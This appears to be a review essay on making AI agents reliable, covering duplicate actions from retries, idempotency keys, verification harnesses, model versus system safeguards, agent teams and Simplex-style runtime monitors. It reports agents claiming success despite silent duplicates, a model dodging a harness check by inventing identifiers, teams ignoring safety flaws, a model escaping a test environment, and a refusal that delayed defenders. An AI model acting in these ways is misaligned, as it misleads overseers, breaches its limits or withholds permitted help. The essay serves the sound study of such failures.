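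An agent that spends ten minutes checking whether a payment went through, then pays again, will pay twice if the first request takes eleven minutes. Waiting longer doesn't rule out duplicates, because the request could be delayed even longer. An agent that never resends avoids duplicates, but the payment fails if the request was lost.

The proof allows an agent to rely on checking only if no request can stay in flight for longer than a known limit. The agent can then wait until the limit has passed, allow for any lag in the service's listings, and check. TCP makes a similar assumption to keep stray packets from an old connection out of a new one. Its standard takes two minutes as the longest that a packet can survive in the network. According to Li, few services that agents use publish such a limit.

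An idempotency key lets an agent retry a request without finding out whether an earlier attempt succeeded. The key is an identifier sent with the request so that the service carries it out at most once, however many times it arrives. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed". The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. At least one copy gets through, and the service acts on only one, even if the original arrives hours later.

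Amazon's cloud guidance, AWS *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, describes the difficulty in similar terms. It is fairly simple for a client to do something at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by resending the request until it gets a confirmation. A key lets the client keep resending while the service ensures that the operation happens at most once.

The payment company Stripe offers such keys. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its programming interface saves the first response for each key and returns it for any later request with the same key, even if the response was an error. If the details of the request have changed, Stripe returns an error instead. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats a request with that key as new. This guarantee has a time limit too, but Stripe publishes the limit, so a harness can stay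 within it.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns these conditions into a rule. A retry is justified if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot have one later, or if a valid key prevents a second effect. A search that finds nothing does not establish either of these.

### Duplicates in 25,930 runs

Li tested how agents behave with Limbo, a set of six simulated services for social media, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. Only billing and one social platform accepted keys. Nine recent models attempted realistic tasks, such as announcing a software release and emailing a summary. Twelve kinds of fault could affect a request. Every task ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once. A program graded all 25,930 runs against a ledger of what the services had done.

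In the main experiment, four of the faults gave these results:

| What the agent received | What the service did | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Acted once, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error | Acted once | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | Acted 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| Success | Acted twice, because the request arrived twice | 74% | 75% |

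The 0.5% applies only to a lost reply after a timeout. In that case, checking shows what happened, and the strongest models nearly always checked. They did worse when the service reported an error, although checking would have worked there too. The models also rarely left work undone out of caution, completing the task in 99% of runs where the request had never taken effect.

With late requests, the same habit of checking led to duplicates, and waiting did not help. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose listings lagged behind its actions, and they waited out the published lag but counted it from the error. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds, the email leaves at 90 seconds, and it appears in the Sent folder two minutes later, at 210 seconds. An agent that waits two minutes from the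 error checks the folder at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives no error to respond to. Almost every model therefore had the same duplicate rate, which mostly reflects how many writes lacked protection.

Being able to check whether a write had gone through sometimes led to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated 28–31% of unprotected writes that they could look up, but only 13% of those they could not. An empty search result gave agents unjustified confidence that it was safe to resend. When the models had no way to check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened and always told the truth. A real operator might be slower or wrong, so asking for help may work less well in practice.

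Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key. For the four models in this test, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Nobody told the models to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of runs with a fault. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent resent a late request with its original key. The duplicates came from 56 cases where the first attempt had no key, 68% of which produced a duplicate, and two cases where the agent made up a new key for the retry.

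### Waiting compared with keys

The proof allows waiting to work if delays have a known limit, so Li also tested harnesses that waited before checking. The table shows how often the agents did everything exactly once, and the average simulated time per run:

| Method | Every late request takes 90 seconds | Late requests take 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
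| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |

With a short, fixed delay, waiting worked better than keys, because agents sometimes forgot to attach a key. A two-minute wait was enough to reach 99%. With unpredictable delays, even an hour's wait was slower and less reliable than keys. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail for some requests if there is no limit on how late they can be.

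### Reports of success

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The duplicates in that 80% were silent errors, because a user reading the report would have had no reason to investigate. Some of the reports were honest mistakes, since an agent that receives a normal confirmation has no reason to suspect that its request arrived twice.

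*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) illustrates why somebody has to check the service itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the checkout for a $15.50 purchase, which left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. A judge that assessed the agent's messages accepted them because they correctly reported that the purchase had earned 155 points. A program that looked up the balance found the error.

Typical users may also see more duplicates than Li did, because Li's instructions explicitly asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. Most of the increase on the resolvable faults came from the weaker models.

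### What a harness can add

A harness can make the check automatic. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call, that works as follows:

1. The wrapper attaches a key to the request and sends it.
2. If the service clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper returns that result.
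3. If the result is unclear, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended change has happened.
4. If the change has happened, the wrapper reports success. If it has not, the wrapper resends the request with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper tries the check again, up to a limit.

The check has to cover the whole result. An invoice record may exist but lack an amount, so a check that only looks for the record would accept half-finished work.

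Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with a small Gemini model on two simulated tasks, in 300 runs. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice. But they had told the comparison agent to retry without checking or using keys. The experiment therefore shows that checking helps, but doesn't measure how much the wrapper would add to an agent that already checks.

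Li's results suggest the wrapper would add little. With a similar wrapper, Claude Opus 5.5 did everything exactly once in 77% of runs, the same as without one. GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%, and the weakest of the four models went from 59% to 62%. Mansoor and colleagues also acknowledge that a wrapper without keys leaves a period in which duplicates can occur.

A more elaborate wrapper in Li's study attached keys where it could, allowed for lags and blocked some repeats. It raised the weakest model from 59% to 76%, but made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late requests. The wrapper told the model it would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then resent requests more often and asked a human for help less often, with the share of late-request runs in which it asked falling from 12% to 3%. Its duplicate rate for late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the wrapper's check could not detect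 late requests either.

Automatic retries are riskier still. Many software libraries resend a failed request without notifying the program that uses them. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library resent the request before the model could check.

Even with perfect information, the harness could not have prevented every duplicate. Li built a version that had complete information about every request still in flight and blocked any unnecessary retry. It reached 87%, but still produced a duplicate in 105 runs, 95% of which involved a request that arrived twice at a service without keys. The extra copy appears after the request has left the harness, so only the service can discard it. GPT-5.6 Sol was run in four harnesses, three of them commercial products or other production tools, and adding keys to every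 write reduced its duplicate rate from 35–37% to zero in all four.

If a service does not accept keys, an engineer has to choose between risking a missed action and risking a repeated one. In an AWS code example, the step that charges a card runs at most once, with retries turned off, while the step that updates a user's record may repeat. A failure may then leave a payment missing, which is usually easier to fix than an unnoticed second charge.

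### Preventing duplicates without knowing what happened

A key can prevent a duplicate payment, but the agent may still not know whether the first payment went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these two problems separately. Xu's harness writes each action to a log on disk, so that the record survives a crash, and then sends the action with a key. After a crash, it queries the service for the action's outcome.

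Across 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system produced no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. When Xu turned off the step that queries the service, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened. With the step on, it could determine this every time. The step obtains the "I did it" that Saltzer and colleagues wanted by querying the service after the original reply is lost.

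The log and the extra checks slowed the full system to about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. The full system also marked an action as complete only when evidence had been saved, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when Xu interfered with saving that evidence. Xu ran the trials on a Windows computer and a Linux computer, using the same 24 constructed cases on both. The results are good evidence of what each mechanism does, but not of how often agents would need it.

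### Deciding whether two requests are the same

A service that uses idempotency keys to detect duplicates still depends on the agent's side sending the same key each time it retries an action. TCP meets the equivalent requirement easily because the sender numbers each byte once and keeps the number with the data. An agent often writes its next attempt from scratch, so it may send a new key for the same action.

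*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied this using failures that agents caused themselves. The agents wrote short programs that made several changes, such as adding a product to a cart, saving an address and placing an order. If the third step failed, the first two had already taken effect. The 13,988 recorded runs included 1,897 failures of this kind, and after 70.6% of these failures the agent rewrote the program and made the earlier changes again.

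Repeating a change is not always harmful, so they examined a sample of 200 such failures more closely. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries (uncertainty range 16% to 34%) left something wrong. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which no key could have prevented. Most of the sample came from older or smaller models in a simulated shop, so the rate may differ for current agents.

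Trofimov and Novikov then had a small open model label its own actions with identifiers. The identifiers made no clear difference in 17 test cases, because the model gave repeated actions new ones. In three cases the harness detected a conflict with work already done, and each time the model got around it by inventing another identifier. Li's agents almost always reused their keys, but they were stronger models and only had to repeat a single call, while the small model was rewriting a whole program.

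Recent models can also get keys wrong. In one RetryBench test, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and the rules for using it, then added an invalid second key. When they described the extra key as an "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 attempts. When they called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11, and didn't retry in the other 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

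The harness could instead generate the key from the request's content, so that identical requests would always have the same key. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how closely two requests had to match. But in 30 cases across the sample, it would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, after a shop rejects an order and the agent empties the cart, the agent may have to add the same product again. Mansoor and colleagues include the approximate time in their keys, which separates repeats that are far apart, but two intentional, identical payments close together would still have the same key.

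The content of a request therefore doesn't always show whether it is a retry. Two $500 transfers to Bob may be one payment sent twice by mistake, or rent for two different months. The service can avoid acting twice on the same key, and the harness can preserve that key through a crash, but somebody who knows what the payment is for has to decide whether there should be one payment or two.

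## Where the ends are and who must be trusted

Under the end-to-end argument, the person who knows whether a second $500 payment to Bob is rent or a mistake is an endpoint of that payment, wherever they are. The computer that sends the request is also at the edge of the network, but it can't make the final check without that knowledge.

Saltzer and colleagues use speech to show how much depends on what the person at the end can do. On a live call, speed matters more than perfect sound, because the listener can ask for a repeat. If the same packets go into a file as a voice message, a short delay on the way to the disk doesn't matter, so there is no longer an objection to resending lost packets. Accuracy also matters more, because the recipient may listen hours later and can't ask for a repeat. Reliability therefore belongs in a different place in each case, even if the network and telephones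 are identical.

Moors puts the ends where information originates or is finally used. On a phone call, the ends are the two people, since the telephones only pass the sound along. Someone chatting with a language model is like the listener on a live call if they can recognise a bad answer and ask again. If they can't recognise one, they are closer to the recipient of a recorded voice message, who can't ask the speaker to repeat something.

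### When the ends do not trust each other

In *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011), Clark, who co-wrote the 1984 paper, and Marjory Blumenthal imagine a person in St. Louis who wants to copy a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She has the San Francisco computer send her a checksum of the file, orders the transfer, and compares that checksum with one the Boston computer sends her for the copy. She is the real end, because the computers only act for her. Her check also depends on their honesty. If the Boston computer deliberately damages the file but reports the checksum of the correct version, the checksums match and she doesn't detect the damage.

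An agent that runs its own tests and reports the results is in the Boston computer's position. A harness avoids this by running the tests itself. Moors describes a similar precaution in military networks, which use commercial computers that nobody has proved trustworthy. The networks encrypt data on the links outside those computers, so secrecy doesn't depend on them.

In the original file transfer example, the parties at both ends wanted the transfer to succeed. Clark and Blumenthal point out that this is often untrue on today's Internet, and that a machine can work perfectly while serving an operator whose interests conflict with the user's. They propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", which means that a function belongs where the user can trust someone to perform it properly, and that the user should choose where.

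Email's original design relied on every server along the way being very dependable, and never confirmed to the sender that a message had arrived. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa whose mail server often crashed or lost messages. Because the people using it could no longer trust the server, they began to number their messages in the subject line and reply with the numbers they had received, doing by hand what TCP does with acknowledgements.

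Sometimes a check in the middle is better than one at the end. A mail server can compare messages to many recipients, which makes spam easier to recognise. It can also stop a virus that would attack the recipient's computer before the virus checker there could run. An AI agent that reads web pages is similarly vulnerable, because a hidden instruction may influence the model as soon as the model reads it.

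### A programmer, a patient and a model as judge

A programmer who asks a model for code is close to an ideal endpoint, because the programmer knows what the program is for, can run it and can ask for changes. Much of the specification may be only in the programmer's head, and some of it may not be decided yet. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* cites research in which people could not settle their criteria for judging a model's output until they had seen some of it. Trying the code is therefore partly how the programmer finds out what it should do. The weak point is the programmer's attention. A programmer who approves a long change without reading it has not checked anything, but the harness receives the same approval as it would after a careful review.

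A patient who asks a model about chest pain knows only part of the specification. The patient knows the symptoms and which risks are acceptable, but a doctor knows what good treatment looks like. The patient is the end by Moors's definition, because the patient uses the answer, but can't make the check that the end-to-end argument requires of the end. Asking again only produces another answer that the patient can't judge.

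Clark and Blumenthal accept that most people lack the skill to verify what a program does, and so choose programs that seem suitable and trustworthy. They would let these users delegate work to a trusted service, with competition to keep it honest. This works for email because people eventually notice missing messages. It should work less well for medical advice, since a patient who gets worse may never learn whether the advice was to blame. Like the recipient of a voice message, the patient needs the answer to be accurate before it arrives. That could mean a better model, sources that doctors have checked, or a doctor who reads the answer first.

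When one model judges another model's work, the user is still the end, because the user has the full specification and the judge has only the part that somebody wrote into its instructions. Even on that part, model judges are weak checks and often share the mistakes of the models they assess, so a judge treated as the end is about as unreliable as the component it checks. The user could still inspect the result, but people usually add a judge to avoid doing that.

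### Safeguards in the model or around it

If the person at the end can't check, the protection has to go somewhere else, and people disagree about where. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model "upstream" and work on a system in its setting "downstream". Safety engineers have traditionally worked downstream, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

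Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with few exceptions safety can't be judged from the model alone. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their best example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may mention only an urgent project deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the person requesting the email never shows to the model, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can do better because they deal with the attachment or web page directly.

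This is the end-to-end argument applied to misuse. The model, like the network, lacks the information needed to do the job completely. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is far easier to detect misuse afterwards, from an account's whole history, than to judge each request as it arrives. The company running the model can do this because, like a mail server that filters spam, it has access to much more than one message.

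Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. A more specific reply is that many developers will never build the checks that end-to-end design leaves to them. The history of networking supports this. According to Moors, most applications rely on TCP's check partly because their developers don't want the burden of writing their own and may not know how to do it correctly. A safeguard in the model protects every application built on it, including those whose developers never considered the danger.

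The disadvantage is that the safeguard's mistakes also affect every application. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* gives an example from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Having to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model without the same restrictions, delayed the company's response. Cisco sells security products and was arguing for fewer restrictions on defenders, but the problem is familiar from networking, where repairs inside the network also burden applications that don't need them.

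A 1998 rule from Saltzer, Reed and Clark, which Clark and Blumenthal quote, helps sort these cases. A shared layer should provide a function only if everyone who uses the layer needs the function and the layer can provide it completely. If the model is the shared layer, refusing to produce sexual images of children passes both tests. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same exception, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Refusing to write phishing emails fails the second test because the model can't identify them, and refusing to analyse attacks fails the first because defenders need the analysis.

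Accurate medical advice meets only one of the rule's two conditions. Every application would benefit from it, but a model can't guarantee it without knowing, for example, what other medicines the patient takes. In the file transfer, a partial safeguard in the network only saved time, because the final check caught the remaining errors. The patient has no such check, so each mistake the model avoids means one fewer wrong answer reaches them. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on flawed medical advice from their argument and say it makes sense to study the models in that case. The two sides therefore disagree less than their essays' titles suggest.

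Safeguards in the model may also cover its words better than its actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites a test of sixteen popular agents in which none scored above 60% for overall safety. The score was 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behaviour safety. The paper argues that no single layer of protection can be enough for agents in dangerous settings, but it presents these figures as consistent with that claim, not as proof.

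### When every agent leaves the check to another

When a system has several layers, each may rely on another to do the checking, as the programmers at M.I.T. relied on the network. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents in teams can do the same. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies that found bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present.

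In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No program could do both on the test set, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

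Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the work among eight programmers who could not talk to one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs detected 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

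Better models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

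The researchers had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs for signs of who had checked what. Teams were less likely to have any agent run the finished program on real data, so fewer of them discovered that it was missing patients. When their agents did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as somebody else's. Much of this is ordinary obedience, since developers train agents to stay within their instructions. An agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can be dangerous too.

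Srinivasan and colleagues then tried other team arrangements. The table shows how much each one raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points over the ordinary team, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after adjusting statistically for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after the adjustment |
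|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole program's safety, and was allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document, which stated the safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The adjustment removes most of the lead's gain but hardly any of the document's. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious. Using both was most reliable, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

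Reviews did not reliably help, whether the programmers reviewed one another, each had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. On the sepsis task, reviews failed to close the gap even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety also failed, and so did telling them to report concerns to the manager.

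Reviewing one programmer's module is like running a checksum on one link. Even if the module is correct, the assembled program can still miss patients. The safety lead was closer to an endpoint, having known the goal, had a reason to test the final result and had the power to fix it.

The evidence for this explanation is good on the sepsis task but weaker on the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents were versions of Claude, and both tasks forced a choice between goals that no program could meet at the same time. The study measured whether teams chose as a single agent would, so it is weaker evidence about tasks with a right answer.

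### A ledger that the agents cannot change

A safety lead is still a model and can make the same mistakes as the rest of the team. Some guarantees can instead come from ordinary software that no agent can alter. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests this approach in a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. The software checks each attempted action against the state of the simulated world, then either records it in a permanent ledger or refuses it and gives a reason.

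The researchers chose five properties in advance:

- There is only one accepted history.
- The software refuses every invalid act with a reason.
- An inhabitant's duties can be recovered from the ledger alone.
- The software never accepts the same work twice.
- The software never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then disabled parts of the programs controlling the inhabitants, fed the programs false information, killed them in the middle of tasks and replaced them with a language model. All five properties held in every run.

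The restarts contrast with fate-sharing in TCP. When the language model restarted in the settlement, it had no memory and read its duties from the ledger. It resumed work, and nothing was accepted twice. A payment agent that crashes needs the same kind of record.

In the experiment with lies, every inhabitant heard about a load of ore that had never existed. In the six runs where they believed it, they tried to act on it about 900 times per run, and the software refused all 5,455 attempts. In three runs where they distrusted the source, they made no attempts. The ledger kept the false claim out of the accepted history, but it could not stop the inhabitants from wasting time on it.

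Marsden and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had designed the software to enforce these properties, and no agent was trying to get around it. All 2,581 of the language model's claims of completed work were true, so the protection against false claims never had to reject one. The experiments covered only one simulated world, and most conditions in this part of the study had only three runs.

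A more basic limit is that the ledger needed access to the truth to refuse false claims. The same settlement's tribunal had to work out from evidence why parts of the mine had collapsed. Saboteurs had cut the supports at night, unseen. In 107 verdicts on sabotaged sites, the tribunal blamed an innocent person 44 times. Its examiners did not look closely for tool marks at a site they already believed was failing, and the saboteurs' damage could itself create that belief. The researchers added a rule that recorded the site's earlier condition, so that a sudden overnight change would prompt a closer look. Wrongful blame fell to 4 cases, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75.

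A harness can check a reported account balance by looking it up, but deciding whether medical advice was sound takes judgment, and even with well-designed rules the harness will get some of those decisions wrong.

### Reliability as a contract between the parts

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* proposes writing down which component must guarantee what. It lists nine obligations that may apply to an agent's answer or action, and assigns each to a component that has the information to meet it. For example, the database must report whether its results are complete.

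In the paper's example of a query with 343 results, suppose 12 of the 100 that reach the agent are in Ohio. Any number of the other 243 could also be in Ohio, so the true number is somewhere from 12 to 255. A program that checks the agent's claims can allow "at least 12" and block "12". It can do this without the right answer, by checking whether the evidence supports each claim.

The database can't establish what the user meant, so by default the contract would mark that part of every answer as uncertified until the user confirms it or answers a clarifying question. A developer could abuse this by marking everything as uncertified to avoid making any unsupported claims. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* would therefore have developers report how many requests get an answer, how often each obligation has valid evidence behind it, and how many answers contain claims that their evidence doesn't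 support.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) applies a similar idea to security. It requires everything an agent executes to reflect what the user intended, even when the agent uses untrustworthy data and tools. The paper divides this requirement into four properties, which cover the tools, the instructions, the model's judgement and the flow of data. It finds that no existing defence provides all four.

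Both papers propose standards without testing a finished system. Their approach suits the programmer better than the patient, because a programmer who learns that nobody has confirmed the meaning of a request can usually clarify it in a sentence. A patient who sees "uncertified" beside a dose knows that nobody has checked it, but still needs a doctor or pharmacist to say whether it is safe.

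## Limiting harm when wrong outputs cannot be detected

After major surgery, a patient can often press a button to get more painkiller from a bedside pump. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the pump as an example of a dangerous device whose operator nobody can verify. The pump has no sensor that measures whether the patient needs another dose, but its designers can still make it block any dose that would take the total for the hour above a set limit.

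An output is correct if it is what the user needed, and safe if acting on it stays within limits set in advance. For example, an unnecessary dose below the limit is incorrect but safe. An engineer may still be able to check whether an output is safe when nobody can check whether it is correct. TCP has no category for incorrect but safe data, because it either delivers the right bytes or reports a failure.

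### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha starts with a case where correctness can be checked. An engineer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that isn't. The system runs the fast program under a timer and lets it rearrange the list only through a small verified component, so the program cannot drop, add or change an item. The system then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final result is always right, even if a person takes the fast program's place.

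A vehicle or aircraft often has no such test, because nobody can say at the time whether a steering command is the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple controller that somebody has, and a monitor that chooses between them:

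1. Before the machine runs, engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always recover.
2. While it runs, the complex controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the machine carries out the command, right or wrong.
5. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
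6. Once the machine is safely back within its limits, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

The monitor has to act before the machine leaves the recoverable states, because afterwards the simple controller may be unable to help.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was introduced. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the 747, which had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

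### When a car has to brake

Consider a car whose steering and speed are under the control of a neural network. The simple controller only brakes, and the monitor has to keep the car from hitting a stationary obstacle. A car travelling at speed v with a steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, plus whatever it covers before the brakes take effect. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the car needs:

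- 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres for braking
- 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres for the delay
- 35 metres in total

If the monitor checks ten times a second, it has to hand over control when the obstacle is about 38 metres away, rather than 35. Before the next check, the network might accelerate the car at, say, 3 m/s². The car would then be 2 metres closer and travelling at 20.3 m/s, and would need 36 metres to stop.

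The monitor's checks don't depend on where the car should be going, so if the network takes a wrong turn, the monitor accepts it as long as the car can still stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticises existing filters for mainly checking for collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is possible. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

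The calculation depends on the assumed braking deceleration. On a wet road, where deceleration is only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor uses the dry-road figure and hands over control 38 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 48 km/h.

The monitor also needs the correct distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from another neural network, the monitor may calculate correctly but for an obstacle in the wrong place. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The paper calls for perception software to report its uncertainty and return "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not treat a guess as a fact.

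### Tests on a fighter jet, a rover and a pendulum

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a fallback other than stopping. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Guardrails passed all 14 tests.

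Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails gradually mixes the fallback into the pilot's commands. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the turn began immediately, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along that path. The aircraft then receives:

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the fallback takes effect. If β is 1, the fallback contributes less than 1% when h is 5, 37% when h is 1, and 100% when h is 0. The pilot therefore flies normally until the aircraft gets close to a limit.

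The Guardrails method needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a limit it can measure and a fallback manoeuvre. The model can be fairly simple; this one treated the jet as a single point and ignored the wind. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond, so a designer would have to set such a limit somewhat below the level that is dangerous.

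These tests used a human pilot, although VISTA can also fly under AI control. The filter works from the commands and the aircraft's state, whoever is flying, so the results are encouraging but indirect evidence for learned controllers.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright, with a simple controller as the fallback. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which the fallback could restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for this calculation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. They report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the networks in both systems.

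They also ran the neural network and the safety software in isolated virtual machines on one chip, and only the safety software's machine controlled the sensors and motors. A crash, a late answer or a break-in on the network's machine would therefore leave the monitor and the simple fallback controller working. Sha likewise requires that faults in the complex part of a system can't corrupt the simple part.

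Similar designs are now used in ordinary cars. According to NVIDIA, its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned system for most of the driving, with a conventional safety system running in parallel. Because it is a driver-assistance product, a person is also at the wheel. The company's announcement gives no figures for how often the safety system intervenes or how often those interventions are warranted.

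### When a wrong output has a limited effect

Du and Chan treat a wrong setting from a language model as a disturbance of limited size, but they admit that the model's error is "not yet a bounded disturbance". A model can assign a high probability to a wrong output, so its output probabilities can't be used to determine how large or frequent its errors are. Du and Chan call finding a bound on this error the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

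Their formula requires only that errors above a given size have a known, small probability, which is weaker than a firm limit on error size. A small probability may not be enough for a system that runs all day. If the model chooses a new setting every minute and one in a thousand is dangerously wrong, it will choose a dangerous setting about once every 17 hours.

A harness can firmly limit the size of an error even if the model can't. Suppose a model sets a building's target temperature, and the harness accepts only values from 18 to 24 degrees. However badly the model fails, the target can't be wrong by more than 6 degrees, provided the right target is in that range. If the heating controller changes its power by 200 watts per degree, the error in power is at most 1,200 watts. Du and Chan similarly note that a safety filter caps the effect of an error whatever its cause.

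The model must also have no other way to affect the building. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as models get closer to direct control. They are strongest when a model writes a controller that engineers verify before use, weaker when it adjusts the settings of a verified controller, and weakest when it issues commands itself.

Limiting each action does not always limit the total. An agent limited to $200 per payment can still empty an account by making enough payments, so the harness also needs a limit on the total amount. A limit also needs a quantity to measure, and a one-line email that reveals a trade secret has no such quantity.

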